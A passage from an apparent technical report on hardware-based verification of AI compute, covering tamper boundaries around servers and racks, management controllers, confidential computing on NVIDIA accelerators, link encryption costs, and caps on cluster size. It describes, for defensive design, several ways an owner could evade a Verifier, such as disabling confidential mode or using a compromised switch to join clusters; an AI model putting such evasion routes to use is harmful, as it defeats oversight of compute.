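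One compromise would split the BMC's job in two. A small controller inside the boundary would handle power, start-up and updates. It would send out temperatures and fault reports, and accept only a short list of requests, such as a restart. New firmware would need the Verifier's signature as well as the owner's. Technicians could still diagnose many faults remotely, but they would lose the general-purpose access they use to deal with unexpected faults.

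### The replaceable management module

In some servers, the BMC is on a plug-in module instead of the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for these modules, which handle both management and security. An operator can use one module design with several motherboards and replace a module that has a security flaw without replacing the motherboard. The NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical interfaces.

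Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing this module with a guarantee processor. The accelerator's performance depends little on the module, so changing it should be less disruptive than changing a network card. The module already receives information about the board, such as its power use, and engineers might be able to let it read the HBM over PCIe.

Their main objection is that the module is not on the main data path, which may make its readings easier to falsify. The module would also be too slow to follow every step of a computation. Even with an H100's whole PCIe connection to itself, it could read only about 4% as much data as the accelerator moves to and from memory, which is enough for occasional snapshots.

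The module is better suited to enforcing simple rules, because it controls the server's power. It could check a licence's signature without seeing any of the accelerator's data, and shut the server down if the licence expired. But an owner could swap the governed module for an ordinary one. Preventing this would require either an accelerator that won't start without the right module or a casing that covers the slot, which would also make the module harder to replace.

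### Open roots of trust

A Verifier who leaves a controller outside the boundary needs some way to find out what firmware it is running. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust designed for this. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware. Chipmakers build Caliptra into their own products, which could include CPUs, accelerators, network cards, drives and BMCs. In outline, it works like this:

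1. When the chip starts, code fixed in the silicon runs first and derives a secret from a value unique to that chip.
2. This code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and computes the firmware's hash.
3. It combines the hash with the secret to derive a new signing key, then hands over to the firmware.
4. Altered firmware has a different hash and so receives a different key, which means it cannot sign reports as if it were the original.

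If every controller in a server contained such a block, the Verifier could collect a signed report from each one instead of relying on a bill of materials. This would only partly solve the problem of the BMC, because genuine firmware still carries out commands from an administrator with the right password, and a report on the firmware does not show which commands the administrator has given.

An open design also lets rival states examine the root of trust before they agree to rely on it, although they still have to trust the factory. Petrie and Aarne would ideally use quantum-resistant signatures for the guarantee processor, and they cite zeroRISC's work on such signatures for OpenTitan, another open root of trust.

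### Who controls the host in Confidential Bare Metal?

In the usual cloud arrangement, the cloud company runs the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer trusts neither. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers (isolated packages of software) follows this arrangement. A key service releases the model's decryption key into protected memory only after attestation succeeds, so the host never has access to the unencrypted model.

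Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal, added in 2026, gives the whole host to the customer. Nvidia says AI labs and other model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The model owner now runs the host's operating system and drivers, so these become trusted, and the provider's hypervisor is gone. The product page does not list the trusted components or mention the BMC. If the provider keeps the BMC, as Lambda does in its own service, a company outside the trusted boundary still controls the power and the start-up sequence.

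Hydra Host sells a similarly named "confidential metal" service, which relies on Intel TDX and a confidential virtual machine. The company claims that neither its own staff nor the facility's operator can access what is inside, but Intel's exclusion of physical attacks applies here too.

Both services protect a model from the company that houses the server. A Verifier often has the opposite problem, because the model owner may be the Prover. Confidential Bare Metal then gives control of the host's software to the party the Verifier is trying to check. It would be useful for governance if a neutral party ran the host, or if attestation showed that the host ran only software both sides had approved.

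### Sealing the whole server

Putting everything inside one casing works with existing machines. Traffic between the CPU, its memory and the accelerators can stay unencrypted, since an attacker would have to break into the casing to reach it. Drives and network cards could go in a separate compartment that technicians can open, because encryption can protect the data they handle. Replacing a failed memory module or regulator would still mean breaking the seal.

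The casing has to let in power, cooling, network traffic and at least one management connection. Traffic over the network and management connections reaches a large amount of trusted software, including the operating system, drivers and BMC firmware. A flaw in any of this software could let an attacker in without leaving a mark on the casing.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing secure physical enclosures for AI hardware, according to a hiring post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. The company claims that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, which would stop attackers from extracting confidential data, stealing model weights or disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. It was recruiting an electronic engineer and an embedded systems engineer, whose duties included designing and prototyping hardware, so the product was probably still in development.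 A Verifier would need independent tests before relying on TamperSec's claims. Even if the claims are accurate, they concern tampering with the chips, so the BMC would need separate restrictions.

### Treating the host as hostile

The alternative is to trust only the accelerator and the gateway through which data enters it. Engineers at Microsoft and Graphcore built a prototype for Graphcore's GC200, an accelerator with about 900 megabytes of memory on the die. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all the host's software, has physical access to the host, and can alter anything that travels between the host and the accelerator. A job runs as follows:

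1. The developer compiles the job in advance into a program that fixes every calculation and data transfer.
2. The accelerator's root of trust signs an attestation that identifies both the device and the job.
3. The parties supplying data check the attestation and then release their decryption keys to the accelerator.
4. The host delivers the encrypted code and data over PCIe. Circuits on the accelerator decrypt them at the full speed of the link, 32 gigabytes per second.
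5. Once the job is in place, the host can no longer change it or reconfigure the accelerator.

The host can still withhold data, but this only delays or stops the job.

The added circuits took up less than 1% of the chip. In tests on a development board, they slowed training by less than 5%, and the system was up to 17 times faster than confidential computing on AMD CPUs. The prototype suggests that workload attestation does not always need a trusted host CPU, which GPUs require because of the way they work.

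The design would be hard to transfer to a GPU, because the GPU's host determines what to run as the job proceeds. Either the developer would have to fix the whole job beforehand, as on the GC200, or a gateway inside the boundary would have to check each instruction from the host.

The prototype also had a small version of the BMC problem. Its root of trust was a separate chip, connected to the accelerators through a microcontroller that started them up and monitored their power supply. The engineers had to trust that microcontroller's firmware and the wiring around it. The links between accelerators were also unencrypted. Vaswani and colleagues say that moving the root of trust onto the die and encrypting the links would fix both weaknesses. As built, the prototype would need a tamper boundary around at least the board. The researchers' threat model also excluded most attacks that use physical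 probes on the accelerator, so an owner with a laboratory would remain a threat.

For GPUs already in data centers, sealing the server is the more realistic way to support workload attestation, as long as the designer also limits what the BMC can do. The hostile-host approach looks better for new accelerators, because the Verifier doesn't have to trust the host CPU, its memory or most of the BMC's powers, and technicians can repair that hardware without breaking a seal.

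## Is the rack a natural boundary?

A casing around one server leaves an NVL72's busiest wiring exposed, because each server is only a tray with four of the machine's 72 accelerators. A casing around the whole rack encloses that wiring, but it also encloses coolant pipes, power supplies and dozens of management controllers, in a cabinet that its manufacturers designed for quick repair.

### Seventy-two accelerators in one cabinet

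The GB200 NVL72 is a steel cabinet 2.24 metres tall, 0.6 metres wide and 1.07 metres deep. NVIDIA's slides at the chip conference Hot Chips (2025) show ten compute trays at the top, nine switch trays in the middle and eight more compute trays below. The compute trays hold 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs in total. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to its own version of the rack, each switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips.

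The scale-up network runs down the back of the cabinet. Four cartridges hold more than 5,000 copper cables between the accelerators and the switches, as NVIDIA (2024) explained when it published the design for other companies to use. Each accelerator can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over these cables, counting both directions. That is 18 times the capacity of its 400-gigabit network card. (NVIDIA's own comparison with 400-gigabit Ethernet gives 36 times, but it seems to count both directions for NVLink and only one for Ethernet.)

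The trays share their power and cooling. Eight shelves of power supplies convert the building's alternating current to about 50 volts of direct current and feed it to a metal bar that every tray plugs into. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and Supermicro lists 125 to 135 for its version. Coolant flows through shared pipes to metal plates on the CPUs and accelerators, while fans cool parts such as the drives. In the later GB300 version, liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat and air removes 18, according to Lenovo.

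A technician installs a tray by sliding it in. The power, coolant and NVLink connectors at the back line up by themselves, with enough play to allow for small misalignments, as ServeTheHome describes.

### What Vera Rubin changes

The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same number of accelerators and CPUs and takes up the same floor space, but has four switch chips in each switch tray instead of two. NVIDIA's technical introduction listed 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink capacity for each accelerator, twice the previous figure, while the company's current product page lists 3. That page doesn't include the rack's power. It lists 40,000 accelerators for a 100-megawatt site, which works out at 180 kilowatts for every 72, presumably including cooling and networking.

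Some of the mechanical changes would make the rack easier to seal. Rubin's compute trays have no fans. A GB300 rack removes 18 kilowatts by air, which takes about 1.5 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 10°C, so a casing around it would need large vents. A casing around a Rubin rack might need only pipes for cooling.

Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which saves energy but leaves less thermal margin for a protective layer between a chip and its cold plate. With coolant at that temperature, the 2-centimetre copper wall in Petrie and colleagues' example would put the die at about 87°C.

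Rubin also stores energy in the rack to even out its power use. NVIDIA describes a system that turns sharp swings into gradual ramps between a fixed floor and ceiling, with software that can add or move work to keep power above the floor. A meter on the rack's supply may therefore reveal less about the work inside than Kimpson's experiments with supply current suggest. The Verifier would want the meter between the energy storage and the trays, which would put it inside the boundary.

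### Why the rack is attractive

In an NVL72, a boundary around the rack encloses the whole scale-up network, so it can protect the fastest links even if they carry unencrypted data. This makes the rack particularly useful for limiting cluster size, because the 72 accelerators inside have far faster links to each other than to anything outside it.

The network stays in one rack partly because it uses copper links, which work only over short distances at these speeds. NVIDIA told ServeTheHome that using copper instead of optical links saves about 20 kilowatts per rack. An NVIDIA product director told eeNews Europe that the copper design has to fit in a single rack. But NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* also lists the version that spreads 72 accelerators over two racks, so the one-rack limit isn't absolute.

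The rack also corresponds to a unit of work, at least for running models. Software can treat a Vera Rubin rack as one large accelerator, and the rack holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would fill about a twentieth of that. But NVIDIA projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in one month would take 16,000 Rubin accelerators, or about 222 racks. A rule about the largest training runs therefore has to account for what passes between racks, however well each one is sealed.

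A standard rack would let one company design a casing for many customers. More than 80 companies support the rack design that Vera Rubin uses, and the design's dimensions stayed the same from one generation to the next. But AMD's competing Helios rack follows a different specification, Open Rack Wide, according to VentureBeat.

The rack's weight also helps a little. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar, so a thief is unlikely to remove one unnoticed and would take the trays instead.

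The difference in bandwidth between connections inside the rack and those leaving it is also shrinking. Each Rubin accelerator has 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity, four times as much as each accelerator in NVIDIA's GB200 rack. NVLink is now only about 7.5 to 9 times faster than the network, depending on which of NVIDIA's NVLink figures is right, down from 18 times in the GB200 rack. If this continues, the edge of the rack will be a less obvious place to divide one machine from the next.

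### Pods and gateway machines

The Oxford report argues for governing accelerators in "pods", groups that connect to the outside world through a gateway machine. An NVL72 is an obvious candidate for a pod because the heaviest traffic already stays inside it. The Verifier could then concentrate on the gateway and making sure there is no other way out.

According to NVIDIA, a GB200 rack has 72 single-port network cards and 36 dual-port DPUs, so data can currently leave through 144 high-speed ports. Turning the rack into a pod would mean removing or sealing most of these ports and routing the remaining traffic through the gateway.

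The speed the gateway needs depends on what the rack is used for. Suppose a rack serves a model to users and produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each. That is 4 megabytes per second, about a millionth of what its 72 network cards could carry. Limiting the gateway to that rate would barely affect the service, but it would make the rack almost useless as part of a larger training run. Sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost six days. Training runs normally exchange updates far more often than that, although compression and less frequent exchanges would make the limit less effective.

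A speed limit gives less protection against theft, because at 4 megabytes per second a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about three days. The gateway would also have to examine the outgoing data.

A rack used in large training runs needs a fast gateway. The gateway would have to handle up to 3.6 terabytes per second in each direction on a GB200 rack, and four times that on Rubin. Networking equipment of that capacity would be much harder to inspect than a small computer that passes text. Pods therefore seem best suited to agreements that separate racks for running models from racks for training them.

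### What gets in the way of sealing it

The main objection to a rack-sized boundary is that people need to open the rack, and its designers have worked hard to make this easy. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that assembling one GB300 compute tray took about 100 minutes, and that the Vera Rubin design cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18. A technician can remove a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. A compute tray has to go offline for maintenance, but the other trays can keep running.

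These features mean that someone might legitimately open a governed rack at any time, so its sensors could not treat every opening as an attack. A technician who pulls out one tray also gets access to the connectors behind it. Someone would have to supervise the repair, or each tray would need its own protection.

NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes an installation of eight GB200 racks, specifies that the customer owns and manages the hardware, either in its own building or in a commercial data center. The people with a reason to touch a rack could include the owner's technicians, the landlord's staff, the server maker's engineers and cooling contractors. Under a governance agreement, most of them would work for the Prover or be paid by it.

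A casing around the rack would also need openings for everything the rack uses. The table lists what would have to cross the casing for a GB200 rack. The counts come from NVIDIA's documents, and the consequences are inferences.

| Crossing | In one rack | What the owner could do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Network ports | 144 on network cards and DPUs | Bring in or take out models, data and instructions |
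| Management lines | Two switches serving 63 management controllers | Restart, update or reconfigure almost any part |
| Serial ports | One for each NVLink switch | Log in to the switch directly |
| Power | Supply cables to eight power shelves | Cut or disturb the power |
| Coolant | Supply and return pipes | Overheat the rack, or reach inside if a pipe is wide enough |
| Air | Vents for the fan-cooled parts | See or reach inside |

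The 63 controllers make the BMC problem much larger. Each compute tray has a BMC of its own and one for each of its two DPUs, and each of the nine switch trays has another. The switch trays are also computers, with an operating system and the software that controls the NVLink network. Without opening the casing, an owner with the administrator's password might be able to change how the accelerators connect. A sealed rack would need to restrict these commands as a sealed server does, but on several kinds of controller.

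### Switched racks and grids

Whether a sealed rack can go without repairs depends partly on how its accelerators connect. In an NVL72, data passes from one accelerator to another through a single switch, so if one accelerator dies, the others can still reach each other. NVIDIA says a Vera Rubin rack can also route traffic around a missing switch tray and run with some of its trays absent. The operator of a sealed rack might plan work around 64 accelerators, keep the other eight as spares, and leave the dead ones inside. How long the spares would last depends on failure rates.

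Google was building at rack scale before the GB200 appeared (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*), but its accelerators, called TPUs, form a grid instead. Each TPU connects directly to its neighbours, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. Traffic therefore has to go around a dead TPU, and software that expects a complete grid may not be able to use that part of the machine at all.

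In Google's TPU v4, each rack holds 64 chips in a 4×4×4 block. Optical switches between the racks can replace a faulty block with a spare, so the whole machine doesn't have to stop. But one failed chip can take 63 working chips out of service until someone repairs the rack, so a casing that nobody may open becomes much more expensive.

The TPU design also weakens the main argument for a rack boundary. Each of the block's six faces has 16 links that leave the rack, one per chip, for a total of 96. These links are part of the scale-up network, which is the fastest, so a casing around a TPU v4 rack would cut through that network, much as a casing around one tray does in an NVL72. The rack is a natural boundary for some accelerators because of how their manufacturers happened to connect them.

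### From a protected server to a protected rack

NVIDIA has also been extending a cryptographic boundary from the server to the rack. Each generation of its confidential computing protects more of the machine, but it is less clear that the company claims more protection against physical attack.

The first version came with Hopper. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) divides physical attacks into "basic" ones, which are within the system's scope, and "sophisticated" ones, which are not. Its example of a basic attack is a device that records data on the PCIe or memory wires, but it doesn't define where sophisticated attacks begin.

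Nertney also names NVLink among the connections an attacker might try to read, and claims that the chip encrypts everything entering or leaving it. In the updated white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) leave NVLink out of that passage and acknowledge that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted when eight Hopper accelerators work together.

Blackwell's NVLink encryption may not be available in a GB200 rack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list an Intel or AMD CPU as a requirement, but the rack uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPU. An NVIDIA comparison table also marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace. However, a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says the lack of support is specific to a smaller chip, which implies that the GB200 does support confidential computing. Unless NVIDIA settles the question,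 a designer should assume that NVLink traffic in a GB200 rack needs physical protection.

Rubin is the first generation for which NVIDIA claims protection across the whole rack. NVIDIA describes one security domain that spans 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The system encrypts traffic between CPUs and accelerators, between accelerators, and over PCIe. A customer can check the hardware, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that NVIDIA supplies.

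| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic | NVIDIA's position on physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 accelerators with an Intel or AMD CPU | Unencrypted | Covers basic attacks, excludes sophisticated ones |
| Blackwell | 8 accelerators with an Intel or AMD CPU | Encrypted | Same as Hopper |
| Rubin | 72 accelerators with 36 Vera CPUs | Encrypted | Not addressed in the main product descriptions |

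NVIDIA claims that Rubin keeps models and data safe from the cloud provider's infrastructure. Neither its technical introduction to Rubin nor its confidential computing page discusses what happens if the provider opens the hardware. Neither document repeats or withdraws the earlier exclusion of sophisticated attacks, so it is safer to assume that the exclusion still applies. VentureBeat's account of the new rack, though enthusiastic, also says that hardware confidentiality alone won't stop a determined adversary.

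There seems to be no published independent test of Rubin's rack-wide protection, physical or otherwise. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes experiments with Hopper's driver, the only open-source part of the system, but its account of the components its researchers could not reach is speculative. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* examines whether attestation works consistently across Intel CPUs and H100s on Google Cloud. Both studies concern Hopper, and opening the chip was not an aim of either.

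Proving that a rack is intact may be difficult. NVIDIA gave a talk at the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit on the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system. The Verifier would also need evidence that all the signed reports come from the same rack.

### What encryption does and does not replace

If the encryption works as NVIDIA describes, a casing no longer has to protect the 5,000 cables or the connectors behind each tray. Someone who tapped a cable would get unreadable data. Altering a message or resending an old one would cause an error, because the receiver checks a code in each message against its own key and counter. Technicians could replace cable cartridges and other passive parts without supervision.

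The switches are less clear, because they can add together results from many accelerators, and a switch normally has to read numbers to add them. NVIDIA's descriptions of Rubin do not explain how this works with encrypted NVLink traffic, but the conference talk on attestation includes the switches, which suggests that they are part of the trusted system. If so, they need the same physical protection as the accelerators, even though they are in the trays that technicians can most easily remove.

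The chips at the ends of each cable still need protection, since they hold the keys. Rubin's CPUs keep their working memory on replaceable modules, which makes repairs easier but also gives an attacker easier access to the memory wires. NVIDIA's list of encrypted connections does not include those wires. The attacks by KU Leuven and by Chuang and colleagues exploited this kind of access on Intel and AMD systems, though they may not work on NVIDIA's CPU.

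A more basic problem for governance is that the operator may be able to turn the protection off. Nertney explains that on Hopper, the operator can enable or disable confidential mode with a command from the host or the BMC. The accelerator still works with the mode off, so the operator could train a model without producing any attestations. Firmware that blocked the accelerator from running with confidential mode off could prevent this.

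Confidential mode can even withhold data the Verifier needs. On Hopper and Blackwell, it disables the performance counters, because they might reveal what a customer is doing, and limits the BMC to general information about the accelerator's health. A guarantee processor that relied on either source would lose that data. NVIDIA would have to add a protected channel that gives the Verifier the usage data it needs without revealing the customer's work.

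A GB200 rack therefore probably needs a casing around the whole cabinet if the rule depends on NVLink traffic, which makes repairs difficult. On Rubin, a designer who trusts the encryption could put a smaller casing around each compute tray and each switch tray. A technician could then replace a whole tray without exposing the others, and the Verifier would have to check only the old tray and its replacement.

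## How do data links leave each boundary, and what protects them?

A designer can protect a data link by enclosing it within the tamper boundary or by encrypting the data it carries across the boundary. Encryption is easier when there is less data, and a larger boundary usually has less data crossing it.

### How much data crosses each boundary

The table compares an H100 in an eight-accelerator server with a Rubin accelerator in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The H100 figures come from Petrie and Aarne, and the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA. Figures are in gigabytes per second per accelerator, counting both directions. "Board" means a single socketed module for the H100 and the combined board for Rubin.

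| Boundary | What crosses it: H100 | What crosses it: Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die alone | HBM 3,000; NVLink 900; PCIe 128 | HBM 19,200; NVLink 3,000; CPU link 900; PCIe 256 |
| Package | NVLink 900; PCIe 128 | NVLink 3,000; CPU link 900; PCIe 256 |
| Board | NVLink 900; PCIe 128 | NVLink 3,000; PCIe 256 |
| Server | Network, at most 128 | NVLink 3,000; network 450 |
| Rack | Network, at most 128 | Network 450 |
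| Hall | The site's outside connections | The site's outside connections |

As the boundary widens, the H100 traffic crossing it falls in two large steps. A boundary around the package encloses the HBM, which accounts for about three quarters of the data leaving the die. A boundary around the server also encloses NVLink, leaving about 3% of that data to cross. This network figure is a maximum because an H100 reaches the network through its PCIe link.

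In the Rubin rack, moving the boundary from the package to the board or server reduces the traffic crossing it much less, because NVLink crosses all three boundaries. Moving it to the rack cuts that traffic to about 2%. NVIDIA also sells Rubin in an eight-accelerator server, which keeps NVLink inside the server, as with the H100. Traffic leaving the hall depends on how much outside network capacity the operator buys, so there is no standard figure per accelerator.

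According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's NVLink figure in early September 2026 without announcing it, and cut the listed HBM bandwidth, which had been 22,000 gigabytes per second. The network figure rose by 12.5%, also without explanation. NVIDIA may have started counting the DPU in each tray, whose 800 gigabits per second would add exactly 12.5% to the 6,400 that the tray's other network cards provide. If so, governing only those other cards would leave a fast link uncovered.

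### What encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne base their estimate of 75 operations per byte on AES-GCM, a common encryption method that hides data and also exposes any change to it. The AES part puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they round to 50, and checking for changes takes about half as much work again. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so encrypting a link that carries B bytes per second would use this share of its computing power:

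share = 75B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

For NVLink, B is 900 × 10⁹, and the share is about 3%. The Rubin column below uses the same formula with the 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second that NVIDIA lists for each accelerator.

| Link | Share of an H100 | Share of a Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 11% | 8% |
| NVLink | 3% | 1.3% |
| PCIe | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Network | Included in PCIe | 0.2% |

The PCIe formula in Petrie and Aarne's paper mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth, which would give 11% again. Their stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.

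Encryption takes a smaller share on Rubin because its computing speed has grown more than its link speed. Both columns are order-of-magnitude estimates. An accelerator performs most of its eight-bit operations in circuits built to multiply matrices, which are poorly suited to AES. A real design would use separate circuits for encryption, so the percentages are better read as a rough guide to the extra energy and chip area those circuits would need. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, and O'Gara and colleagues expect the NVLink ports would need their own.

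Encryption can add delay as well as work. AES-GCM limits the delay because the sender can use a key and a counter to prepare a stream of random-looking bits before the data arrives. The sender then combines the data with these bits in one quick step, and the code that reveals changes to the data can follow separately. A counter value must never repeat under the same key, because even one repeat could help an attacker recover secret information. A device that loses track of its counter during a power cut should restart with a new key.

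If the encryption circuits cannot keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random sample of the traffic:

1. The two devices share a secret key and a secret random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code. The others carry a fake code that looks the same.
3. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine codes.

If the receiver checks one block in 100, someone who alters a single block will escape detection 99% of the time, but someone who alters 500 has less than a 1% chance of escaping. Sampling should catch large-scale interference, but it could easily miss one false message about how many operations an accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating such messages. Authentication leaves the data readable, so it cannot protect secret model weights on an exposed cable.

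### A checkpoint on the data path

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing the data, but it does not stop the accelerator's owner from sending whatever they like. The Interlock, which counted operations in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ cap, is a checkpoint that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. It can record the traffic, block it, or refuse to supply the keys for an unapproved connection.

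The Interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need less confidential information from the accelerator's manufacturer and could adapt it to a new accelerator more quickly. A simpler version reads the data from a buffer and leaves encryption to other circuits, but the Verifier then has to trust those circuits too.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several places for an Interlock. The traffic figures below follow from the first table.

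| Position | Traffic to handle for each accelerator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Potentially all of it | The manufacturer has to redesign the chip |
| Chiplet beside the die | About 1,000 GB/s on an H100, 4,200 on Rubin | It takes up space where distance slows the memory |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s on an H100, 19,200 on Rubin | It misses data that never enters the memory |
| Network card | At most 128 GB/s on an H100, 450 on Rubin | It misses NVLink traffic |
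| NVLink switch | 900 GB/s on an H100, 3,000 on Rubin | It misses traffic that takes another route |

Putting Interlocks in the switches is also a problem in a Vera Rubin rack, because each accelerator connects to all 36 switch chips. An Interlock in one switch would receive only a small part of an accelerator's traffic, so all 36 would need one. Each Interlock would have to handle about 6 terabytes per second.

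An Interlock on the fastest links would also need frequent redesign as link speeds rise. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 160 gigabytes per second for the first NVLink generation in 2016, so Rubin's links are almost 19 times as fast. A device that only takes occasional measurements would not have to match link speeds as closely.

The network card is the most practical position for existing machines. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and their designs are usually simpler than a CPU's. Amazon's Nitro system is a commercial precedent, moving security-sensitive work from the host onto the card to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But large cloud companies have built their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these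 systems with a governed version, at a cost.

Data must also have no way out except through a governed card. chuanli11's *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 network ports on the rack, twice as many as on its predecessor. Each port would need a governed card, and the DPUs would have to be governed too. As in the training cap example, the casing would have to enclose every accelerator that NVLink joins, eight in an H100 server and 72 in a Vera Rubin rack.

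### Forming an encrypted cluster

The accelerators need a way to exchange keys before they can encrypt their traffic. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that uses slower public-key encryption to deliver the keys, then switches to AES-GCM for the data:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using each device's unique identifier.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own device in this plan and lists the devices it needs to send to.
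3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside governance system for permission and receives the keys with an approval certificate, which can include limits on bandwidth or time. In the other, it looks the keys up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the copies.
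6. Each recipient decrypts its copy. It may also check that it has permission to receive data from that sender.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

If clusters must ask for permission, a regulator gets a record of every cluster before it starts work and can refuse it. Each new cluster also depends on the regulator's system being available. A local table avoids this dependence and doesn't disclose the clusters to the regulator.

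Giving each sender a single session key keeps the number of keys small. If all 72 accelerators in a rack communicate directly, they need 72 session keys. With a separate key for each sender-recipient pair, they would need 5,112.

The drawback is that one recipient's keys expose everything its senders transmit, as with a compromised package. In this rack, each accelerator holds the session keys of the other 71, so a breach of one exposes more traffic as the group grows. With separate keys, the same breach would expose only traffic to and from the compromised device.

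The occasional signatures that Petrie and Aarne suggest would reveal a forgery only afterwards and would not stop anyone from reading the data. The system would also have to allow for lost messages. Replacing the session keys often would shorten the period of traffic that a thief could read, provided the Verifier learned of the breach and left the device out of the next exchange.

### Switches that do arithmetic

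A switch that only forwards encrypted data can stay outside the tamper boundary, but many switches for AI clusters also combine data to save time. During training, accelerators repeatedly sum their gradients, and each one needs the total. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator can send its gradients once and receive the sum.

NVIDIA calls this feature SHARP and builds it into Rubin's NVLink switches. The company claims SHARP can cut the traffic for these additions by up to half and speed up one common way of dividing a model among accelerators by up to 20%.

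The switch has to decrypt the numbers before adding them, so Petrie and Aarne make it a full member of the encrypted cluster, with its own keys. In a Vera Rubin rack, this means 36 switch chips need protection as well as the 72 accelerators. The switches can also receive software updates while they are running, so checking their software only at start-up would not be enough.

A compromised switch would be particularly useful for evading a limit on cluster size. To join two clusters secretly, an owner has to pass combined gradients between them, and a switch running SHARP already combines them. The operator could turn SHARP off and leave the switches outside the boundary. Training would be slower, but the Verifier would have far fewer trusted parts to inspect.

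### Limiting the size of a cluster

Whoever controls the keys can also control how many accelerators work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe a fixed set of chips that would test for altered firmware and unauthorised additions, and stop working if they detected either.

The main practical difficulty with a fixed set of chips is replacing broken ones. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The operator needs to replace failed chips without being able to add extra ones, and O'Gara and colleagues list a secure procedure for this as an open problem.

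An adjustable cap on how many partners each chip can have is more flexible, because a replacement with a valid identity can take the place of a failed chip. Only a regulator or another trusted party can raise the cap.

However, limiting each chip's connections does not necessarily limit the size of the cluster. A TPU has at most six direct neighbours in its grid, but racks full of TPUs can work as one machine. The cluster is limited only if the approved connections form a closed group. A single chip cannot confirm this because it has information only about its own connections, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches have the same problem. Cluster management software has information about the whole arrangement, but the owner may be able to tamper with the software. The outside governance system in step 3 of the protocol is a better place for the check, because every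 guarantee processor sends it a list.

A regulator could also let clusters communicate but cap the bandwidth between them. If a set of updates contains S bytes and the link carries B bytes per second, one exchange takes

t = S / B.

For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier gateway example, S is 2 terabytes. A Vera Rubin rack can send about 16 terabytes per second over its network, so the exchange takes about an eighth of a second. With a cap of 1 gigabyte per second for the whole rack, it would take 33 minutes. That delay would ruin a training run that exchanges updates every few seconds, but would take up only about 2% of the time in one that exchanges them once a day.

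The cap therefore has to suit the training methods developers could use, and these are changing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that decentralised training, which needs less communication between groups of chips, could make such caps much less effective. Mild restrictions already seem weak. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with about half the NVLink bandwidth, and overlapped communication with computation to make up for the slower links.

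O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to discourage owners from sending the data through the host CPU instead, though this would probably slow some legitimate work too.

### Moving the optics into the package

Data usually travels between racks as light in optical fibre. In most networks, a pluggable transceiver, a small removable module at the edge of the switch, converts the electrical signal to light. The signal first crosses the switch's circuit board, where it loses strength. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the same package as the switch chip, so the switch no longer needs a pluggable transceiver.

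According to NVIDIA, this reduces signal loss from about 22 decibels to 4, so about 40% of the signal's power survives instead of 0.6%. NVIDIA also claims that the network becomes about five times more power-efficient. The company developed the technology for efficiency and reliability, so its effects on governance are mostly inferred.

With the transceiver inside the package, an attacker can no longer reach its socket or the wiring that leads to it. NVIDIA's largest new Ethernet switch has up to 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second, which could otherwise mean 512 removable modules for the Verifier to account for. The fibres still leave the package, so the data still needs encryption. NVIDIA also keeps the lasers outside the package, so their light has to cross the boundary too. That light carries no data, but anyone who controls it can shut down the link.

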